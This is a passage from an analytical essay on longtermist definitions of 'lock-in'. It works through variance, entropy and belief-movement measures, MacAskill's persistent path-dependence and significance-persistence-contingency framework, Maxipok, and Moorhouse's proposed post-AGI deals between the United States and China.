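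Statisticians call this the law of total variance. It means that an event can be expected to reduce the variance only to the extent that it might change the expected value. The variance of M can't be negative, so the expected reduction can't be negative either. Frankel and Kamenica show that every valid measure of uncertainty has a corresponding measure of how much news changes a belief, and that the expected reduction in uncertainty equals the expected value of this second measure. For entropy, the corresponding measure is the divergence that Lamberson and Page considered for tipping points.

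The handover to the AI system is a striking case. Before it happened, the two extreme outcomes had a combined chance of 10%, so the handover itself had a 10% chance. In the other 90% of cases, the world keeps its middling prospects and the variance drops to 2.5. The expected remaining variance is

0.1 × 2,500 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 252.25,

which is exactly what it was at the start. The expected value is 50 whether or not the handover happens, so learning which way it went removes no variance on average. It does remove about half a bit of entropy. Someone who cares only about expected value therefore has no reason to encourage the handover or prevent it. If it does happen, though, they suddenly have a great deal to gain by influencing the AI system's goals, if anybody still can.

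An event can also matter a lot but remove very little variance. Before the contest between the two powers, the expected value was 80, because one power favoured the two world orders worth 100 points and the other favoured the two worth 60.

| | Strong influence | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| World orders with at least a 5% chance | From 4 to 2 | Still 4 |
| Fall in entropy | 38% | 1.5% |
| Fall in variance | 85% | 4% |
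| Change in expected value | 18.4 points up or down | 4 points up or down |

With weak influence, the contest barely reduces uncertainty on any of the three scales, despite the eight-point difference between the two victories. Variance makes the contest look minor because it squares the change in expected value, so an event that moves it a tenth as far removes only a hundredth as much variance. Taking the square root undoes this. Removing 4% of the variance corresponds to a typical change in expected value of 20% of the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures how far outcomes typically are from the average.

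So a high threshold for "significant" would exclude many events that are well worth influencing. If we have to choose a threshold, it should depend on how much is at stake.

### A third of the variance in one century

MacAskill's Forethought essay makes the boldest numerical claim about how much will soon be settled. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, and most of that fall to come from things other than the risk that humanity dies out or that AI disempowers it. He doesn't show how he arrived at the figure, but we can use the law of total variance to see what it would involve.

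Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance is 2,500. If a third of that variance, or 833, is resolved by the end of the century, and good and bad news are equally likely and equally large, the expected value will move from 50 to either 79 or 21, since the square root of 833 is about 29. That is a very large change for a hundred years, but even after good news there would still be a 21% chance that the future turned out to be worthless.

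The same third could also describe a century with a one in three chance of settling everything and a two in three chance of settling nothing. In the first version, people in 2100 can be sure that much of the outcome has been settled and much is still open. In the second, they will either have nothing left to influence or be in the same position as we are now. Anyone deciding whether to spend money today or save it for their successors would want to know which version MacAskill means.

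His claim about where the reduction comes from is easier to defend than it looks. In the introduction to *Better Futures*, he gives some figures that he describes as close to his views: a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future that, if we do survive, is less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Take 80% and 10%, and suppose that every surviving future is worth either 0 or 100. A future worth 100 then has an 8% chance, and the total variance is

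0.08 × 0.92 × 100² = 736.

Learning whether humanity survives would change the expected value from 8 to either 10 or 0. The variance of that change is only 16, or about 2% of the total. Removing a third of the variance would therefore depend almost entirely on other events. This could happen if, by 2100, about a quarter of surviving worlds had a 39% chance of a great future and the others had lost any chance of one.

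That result depends on surviving futures differing greatly in value. If every surviving future were worth 10, survival would account for all of the variance, and MacAskill would be wrong about where the reduction comes from. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much better some surviving futures are than others, which the earlier essays in his series discuss.

The figure also depends on whether there is a limit to how good or bad the future can be. If we add a one in a million chance of a future worth a million points to the example with even odds of 0 and 100, the variance rises from 2,500 to about a million. A century that settled the choice between 0 and 100 would then remove only about a quarter of 1% of the variance, because almost all of it comes from the one in a million chance. Augenblick and Rabin make a related point about expected values. Somebody whose expectation keeps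 jumping between 0.01 and 0.99 may be rational if there is always a tiny chance of gaining or losing ten billion. So a claim that a third of the variance will disappear means little unless we know the range of values it covers.

### When the odds flip

Augenblick and Rabin's work also suggests a way to handle the earlier example of a coup that cut democracy's long-run chances from 90% to 10% but left the observer exactly as uncertain as before.

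They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This is largest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. They also measure *movement*, which is the square of each change in p, added up over time. Movement can never be negative, so changing one's mind and then changing it back counts twice. Their main result is that a rational person's expected movement always equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. If p changes to q, the difference between the two is

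(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Rational forecasts don't drift in a predictable direction, so p − q is zero on average, and the right-hand side is too.

If democracy's chances are 90% on the day before the coup, the coup might have a 10% chance of succeeding, which would cut democracy's chances to 10%, and a 90% chance of failing, which would raise them to about 98.9%.

| Result of the attempt | Chance of this result | Democracy's chances afterwards | Fall in uncertainty | Movement |
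|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.640 |
| Failure | 90% | 98.9% | 0.079 | 0.008 |
| Average | | 90% | 0.071 | 0.071 |

If we judge each result by how far uncertainty falls, then, strangely, the failed coup helps to lock in democracy, even though everyone goes back to work afterwards, while the successful coup locks in nothing. But both measures give the same result for the attempt as a whole, which can be expected to remove 79% of the initial uncertainty of 0.09.

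This suggests we should ask how much an attempt, election or treaty negotiation can be expected to settle *whichever way it goes*. People planning ahead need to know this anyway. Historians, who already know the result, can use movement to find the days when the most changed.

Extinction can raise the same problem as coups. Suppose humanity had a 99.99% chance of surviving the next ten million years, but then an unforeseeable asteroid killed everyone. There was almost no uncertainty about survival beforehand, so there was almost none to remove. Read strictly, the definition implies that this extinction was not lock-in, although extinction is the report's first example of lock-in. Yet the probability of survival moved by almost 1, the largest possible change.

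The odds of a long-term outcome should rarely reverse. If democracy has a 90% chance of prevailing, the probability that its chances will ever drop to 10% is at most one in nine. If they do drop, the probability that they will later recover to 90% is also at most one in nine. Someone who thinks the world's long-term odds have reversed like this five times in their life has almost certainly been overreacting.

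Real forecasters seem to overreact. Augenblick and Rabin looked at more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the rational pattern after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like noise. If people also overreact to news about the far future, they will see more turning points than there are. We could check this now, without waiting for the outcomes, because the test uses only how forecasts change.

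### Questions that reopen

Events can also increase uncertainty about something that seemed settled. Suppose two ideologies have even chances of ruling the world forever. One of them wins a war, which raises its chances to 99%. Centuries later its government unexpectedly collapses, and its chances fall back to 50%. Then it wins again, and its chances return to 99%.

The observer may still have been right to say 99% the first time, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. But on Augenblick and Rabin's measure, each victory removes 0.24 of uncertainty, so the two together remove 0.48, even though the uncertainty was never more than 0.25. To make the total consistent, we have to count the collapse as a negative amount of lock-in, which cancels out the first victory.

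The uncertainty-reduction definition provides no term for events like the collapse. The idea of a critical juncture covers them better, because Capoccia and Kelemen start with the period in which choices open up and then turn to the decisions that close them again. That opening may be the best time to act. When the ideology has a 99% chance of ruling forever, its opponents can expect to achieve little, but just after the collapse they have as good a chance as anyone. If they looked only for moments when uncertainty was falling, they would notice the second war but miss the years before it, when they could have prepared.

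### Uncertainty about a feature and about its value

A feature of the future can be settled without affecting how good the future will be. Suppose English and Mandarin are equally likely to become the world's language and would serve it equally well. Choosing one removes one bit of entropy about which language people will use, but doesn't reduce the variance in the future's value.

More often a feature does matter, but people disagree about how much. Suppose the future is equally likely to be a dictatorship, a pleasant but limited utopia, or the best future we could achieve, and an event then reveals whether it will be a dictatorship. Ann values these futures at 0, 90 and 100 points, because she thinks the pleasant utopia has most of what matters. Ben values them at 0, 1 and 100, because he agrees with MacAskill that such a utopia might fall far short of the best.

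| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in entropy | 58% | 58% |
| Expected fall in variance | 99% | 26% |

Ann and Ben agree about every probability, so they agree about how much the event settles which future they will get. The event also settles nearly everything Ann cares about. If the news is good, she can mostly stop worrying, while Ben still has most of his work to do.

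## Whether to replace lock-in with persistent path-dependence

To decide what to work on, Ann and Ben each have to ask how much an event changes the value of the future. MacAskill would put this question at the centre. In his Forethought essay, he looks for effects that could answer the wash-out objection, and he uses the term *persistent path-dependence* for effects that meet three conditions. They could easily not have occurred. They will last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And they change the expected value of civilisation, even in the very distant future.

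In a footnote, MacAskill matches the three conditions to contingency, persistence and significance, the criteria he used in his 2022 book to judge the importance of historical events.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turned these ideas into a formula. Take a feature of the world and an event that affects it. Let V be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and let T be how long the feature then lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to V and T. Then

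significance = ΔV / ΔT,

persistence = T,

contingency = ΔT / T.

When we multiply the three together, T and ΔT cancel out, so

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency.

Their worked example is a feature that could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, it would be present only in the second and third periods. The event makes it present in the first and fourth as well. The feature then lasts four periods, so its persistence is 4. Half of that time is due to the event, so its contingency is 1/2. The two extra periods contribute 1 and 8 units, so its significance is their average, 9/2. The change in value is

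9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9,

which is also what we get by adding 1 and 8. The formula is therefore only useful when the three factors are easier to estimate than the total.

For the long-term future, we have to use expected values and expected durations. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that the world adopts a charter of rights from 50% to 60%. If adopted, the charter would last a million years on average and add one unit of value per year. The campaign raises the charter's expected duration from 500,000 to 600,000 years. Persistence is 600,000 years, contingency is 1/6 and significance is one unit per year, so the campaign is worth the product of the three, 100,000 units.

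MacAskill and colleagues warn against estimating each factor's average separately and multiplying them. For example, a new law might be equally likely to be radical and short-lived (10 units of value per century for one century) or mild and durable (one unit per century for ten centuries). It is worth 10 units either way, but its average value per century is 5.5 and its average duration is 5.5 centuries, and multiplying those gives about 30.

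The basic formula also fails if an event makes a feature better or worse without changing how long it lasts. Suppose a new world government makes civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it exists. Then ΔT is zero, and calculating significance would require dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative that defines significance as V / T and contingency as ΔV / V. If civilisation is now worth 95 units instead of 100, its contingency is −5/95, and multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives −5, the correct change in value.

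We still have to choose the feature. If the United States wins the contest with China, its dominance might last only two hundred years but lead to a world order that lasts for millions. Someone who chose American dominance as the feature would record a persistence of two hundred years. They could count everything that dominance leads to as part of its value, but then its persistence would no longer show how long the effects last. The eventual world order would be a better choice, though choosing it requires some idea of which world orders might prevail.

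### Cases that the new concept handles

Persistent path-dependence gives sensible results in several cases that were awkward for definitions of lock-in.

| Event | Could easily not have happened? | Effects last? | Predictably changes long-run value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup cuts democracy's long-run chances from 90% to 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One power wins dominance, but only weakly influences what comes later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
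| A famine kills millions but leaves no trace after a thousand years | Yes | No | No |
| Someone helps a stranger across the road and so changes who is born | Yes | Yes | No |
| The world adopts English instead of Mandarin, which would have served it equally well | Yes | Yes | No |

The coup counts as persistent path-dependence even though it left an observer exactly as uncertain as before. It cut the chance of a democratic future from 90% to 10%. If a democratic future is worth 100 points and a dictatorial one 20, the expected value of the future fell from 92 to 28. The contest for dominance also counts, even if the winner has only weak influence.

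It also doesn't matter whether a ruler can't change course or won't. And we don't have to decide whether booms and busts are one state or two, since making booms longer would be a lasting benefit even though no single boom lasts.

Persistent path-dependence covers some things that hardly anyone would call lock-in. MacAskill suggests that early inventions have had persistently path-dependent effects up to now, because they brought later technological progress forward and made every later generation richer. His other examples are preserving information and avoiding species extinctions. But the benefit of an early invention may not last forever. If society eventually discovers everything there is to discover, getting there a year sooner makes no difference to anyone who lives afterwards.

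The new concept is no more precise than the old one. MacAskill complained that nobody had said how much uncertainty is "notable", but he doesn't say how *easily* an effect must have been avoidable, or what fraction of civilisation's lifetime is *meaningful*. Suppose a constitution has a 99% chance of collapsing within a century and a 1% chance of lasting as long as civilisation does. In expectation, it lasts for about 1% of civilisation's lifetime, and it is unclear whether that fraction is meaningful.

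The formula makes this vagueness less of a problem, because a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. A project with a contingency of 1/2, a persistence of 10,000 years and a significance of one unit per year is worth 5,000 units. Another with the same significance, a contingency of only 1/1,000 and a persistence of 100 million years is worth 100,000. Someone who insisted that the effect could *easily* not have occurred might reject the second project, even though it is worth more.

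### What it leaves out

Persistent path-dependence doesn't require the outcome to be settled. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 points. One event lowers the chance of 100 points to 40%, while another guarantees a future worth exactly 40. Either would lower the expected value from 50 to 40, so they are equally important as cases of persistent path-dependence. But people could still try to improve the odds after the first event, whereas they could do nothing to change the outcome after the second. A philanthropist deciding whether to save money for the next generation would want to know which had happened.

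MacAskill thinks a world dictatorship would clearly be persistently path-dependent, even though the dictator might later give up power. It would make permanent rule more likely, and it would make careful moral reflection less likely because a dictator doesn't have to justify his views to anyone. Under the uncertainty-reduction definition of lock-in, we would also have to ask how many possible futures remained.

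An expected value calculation can account for closure even if the concept leaves it out. Suppose one of two constitutions is worth 100 points and the other nothing, but nobody knows which. Choosing now is worth 50 points in expectation. If people could keep both options open until research identified the better one with 90% reliability, waiting would be worth 90. Choosing now therefore loses 40 points in expectation, and a correct calculation includes that loss. It doesn't include any loss people suffer just from having no way out.

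### The dispute over the word

MacAskill also objects to the word "lock-in" because it can make people underestimate their influence. Someone who learns that the contest between the United States and China won't lock anything in may conclude that it doesn't matter who wins. He says he still uses the word, but only as a useful simplification for large amounts of path-dependence.

Formation Research acknowledges that "persistent path-dependence" may be more precise, but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and easy to understand. This seems a good enough reason for an organisation that wants to draw attention to a neglected risk.

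MacAskill's term can mislead people too. In Paul David's sense, a process can be path-dependent without making anything better or worse, so an economist wouldn't guess from the name that the effects have to change the expected value of the future. The term also has no natural verb form, whereas we can say that a ruler "locked in" a constitution.

Five months after publishing these objections, MacAskill still used the term "lock-in" throughout *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on long-term priorities written with Guive Assadi. The paper defines lock-in as civilisation entering a state, or a state's basin of attraction, that it is "extremely unlikely to ever leave". This is a version of the persistence definition, so lock-in here is more than shorthand for "a large amount of path-dependence". The paper also mentions persistent path-dependence separately, as another way events could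 shape the long run.

It seems best to keep both terms. Persistent path-dependence is the better test of whether an event is worth trying to influence, but we still need a word for the loss of possibilities.

### What it would mean to avoid lock-in

People who worry about lock-in often advise others to avoid it, but the advice changes with the definition.

Under the inescapability definition, a society avoids lock-in by keeping it possible to leave whatever state it is in. For example, it might require regular elections, protect the right to criticise the government, and prevent any small group from controlling all the weapons. Its citizens could still keep the same institutions for ever if they liked them.

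On the persistence definition, avoiding lock-in means keeping a real chance that things will change. This is a stranger goal, because if everyone is free to replace a good constitution but almost certainly never will, it is locked in, and avoiding that would mean making people less happy with it.

Under the uncertainty-reduction definition, the advice to avoid lock-in means keeping the long-run outcome unpredictable, which would forbid even reliable progress. Suppose humanity raises its chance of long-term survival from 80% to 99%. The entropy of whether it survives falls from 0.72 bits to 0.08, so humanity has moved a long way towards locking in its survival. Making sure that slavery never returned would be lock-in for the same reason, yet nobody wants to keep either outcome in doubt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman meant their definition to cover good outcomes as well as bad ones, so this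 isn't an objection to it. But people who use it shouldn't treat "avoid lock-in" as a general rule.

Anyone giving advice about persistent path-dependence would have to recommend bringing about the good kinds and preventing the bad ones. They could not sensibly advise people to avoid it altogether, because preventing extinction is an example of it.

Ord's suggestion that we might lock in the minimisation of lock-in makes good sense on the inescapability definition, even if it sounds paradoxical. It would remove one option, which is the option to remove all the others. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that a free society needn't let people sell themselves into slavery. If each year there is a 0.1% chance that some group uses its freedom to take permanent control, there is a 63% chance that this will happen within a thousand years, so allowing every option now is a poor way to preserve people's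 options in the long run.

But people or machines would have to enforce Ord's rule, and any enforcers strong enough to stop every other group from taking control might take control themselves. If they stopped all other takeovers and had a 0.01% chance per year of becoming tyrants, the risk over a thousand years would fall to about 10%. If that chance were 0.2% per year, the risk would be 86%.

Under the other definitions, the rule is itself a case of lock-in, because it is meant to last and to make permanent tyranny very unlikely. That is no reason to reject the rule, but its supporters would have to say which kinds of lock-in they want to minimise.

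### Lock-in that falls short of catastrophe

MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. In their example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

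They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. With b for the status quo and x for the action,

change in expected value = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

If an intact civilisation is worth 100 points, the world government brings

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

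Maxipok recommends the government because the rule gives no weight to the second part. Losing 5% isn't an existential catastrophe, since an unrecoverable dystopia, as Ord describes it, has little or no value. Someone who used "lock-in" only for catastrophes would therefore miss the main loss from the plan.

Maxipok would be a good rule if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. One reason to think futures divide this way is that any decent civilisation might eventually reach the best outcome. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Another reason is that the best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it have much value. They reply that even then, different groups might control different parts of space, so the value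 of the future would depend on how much space the groups with the best values controlled.

One commenter on the EA Forum doubted that this helps if there are very many groups, because the differences between them would average out. Suppose 10,000 equally rich groups each have an independent 30% chance of using their resources well. The share of resources used well will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%. That share is predictable, but it isn't necessarily hard to influence. If somebody raised each group's chance to 40%, the share would rise to about 40%.

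In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so one case where it gives the wrong answer doesn't refute it. The question is whether some other rule would do better. He also suggested a weaker version of the claim that futures are nearly all-or-nothing. On this view, most possible lock-ins that would lead us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without any such lock-in. They would therefore be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them.

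Whether that is right depends on what we compare the locked-in future with. Suppose a future with nothing locked in has a 10% chance of being worth 100 points and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is 10. Locking in a pleasant but limited utopia worth 5 points gives the world only 5% of the best outcome's value, but half of the expected value without lock-in. MacAskill's view that most surviving futures fall far short of the best therefore supports Cotton-Barratt only if we compare with the best future rather than the likely ones.

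MacAskill and Assadi's replacement rule is to avoid negative lock-in events and improve any that occur. They also suggest giving priority to "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The word "notable" had no such threshold. Even with weak influence, the contest between the two powers changes the expected value by 5%, which is fifty times the threshold. The other commenters' best practical objection was that Maxipok is easier to agree on. Rival governments might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree about which values should last.

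One of the paper's proposals for avoiding lock-in is to make major treaties expire unless governments reauthorise them. This clearly prevents lock-in on the inescapability definition, since each renewal date is a chance to exit, but it may not on the paper's own definition. If a treaty comes up for renewal every twenty years and governments renew it with 99.99% probability each time, it has a 99.5% chance of lasting a thousand years.

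### Deals that cannot wait

Delay also has a downside. In Forethought's paper on post-AGI agreements, Fin Moorhouse argues that some good deals are possible only while people are uncertain. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

Moorhouse's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Without it, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. He assumes that both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. An even chance of winning is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share could give each 5,000.

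In general, a chance p of winning is worth 10,000^p units, which is the least a government would accept instead:

| America's chance of winning | Least America would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

An even split is acceptable to both sides as long as America's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range some deal is still possible, but on increasingly unequal terms, and once one side is certain to win, it has nothing to gain by sharing.

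A permanent deal that nobody could break would be lock-in on all three definitions, because it would leave no exit, last a very long time and end the uncertainty about who will dominate. Refusing the deal would also lead to lock-in, because the race would settle who dominates. The governments can therefore only choose between kinds of lock-in, and sharing would probably leave more moral views with some influence. Moorhouse thinks this matters because two systems could learn from each other and trade, whereas a single autocrat could impose one set of values with no chance of exit.

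These deals depend on what the governments themselves know. A well-informed observer might already be sure that America would win without a deal, but as long as neither government knows this, both have reason to sign. So people can lose the chance to make a deal just by learning something, even if no event has settled the outcome. Moorhouse's deals about morality work the same way. Ava might care much more about having resources if there are objective moral facts, while Ben cares equally either way. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if a trusted AI system concludes that such facts exist, and that she will pay him if it concludes the opposite. They have to agree before they know the answer, because afterward the one who would have to pay will refuse.

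Moorhouse worries mainly that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. He suggests safeguards, such as letting people stake no more than 10% of their future resources, or letting a later AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

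Deals could also expire, which the people who want to keep exits open would prefer. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, which may have made it easier to sign. But suppose the two governments agree to share equally for twenty years, and by the end America has a 99% chance of winning any new race. On the figures above, China could get at most 880 of the 10,000 units in a new deal, instead of the 5,000 that a permanent deal would have guaranteed. Expecting this, both sides might start racing before the deal ran out.

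Whoever becomes strong enough to take everything will want to break a permanent deal, and no higher authority can stop them. Moorhouse suggests that each side could hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish even its own government for cheating, or that the two sides could build a joint force to punish cheating. He is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but the same enforcement would make it hard to correct a mistake in the deal's terms.

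Readers of his summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed other deals. Cotton-Barratt asked why the governments should fix the terms when they could agree on general principles and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly later. This would settle less in advance, but it would make the choice of interpreter extremely important. OscarD preferred a single superintelligence that both countries designed together, because two separate camps might threaten or fight each other. That would avoid some of the dangers of rivalry, but it would give up the alternative system that Moorhouse wanted to preserve.

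Michael Dickens would rather the two governments agreed not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. If they kept that agreement, neither could use superintelligence to gain an advantage over the other, so they would also have longer to negotiate a fair division while both still had something to gain from it.
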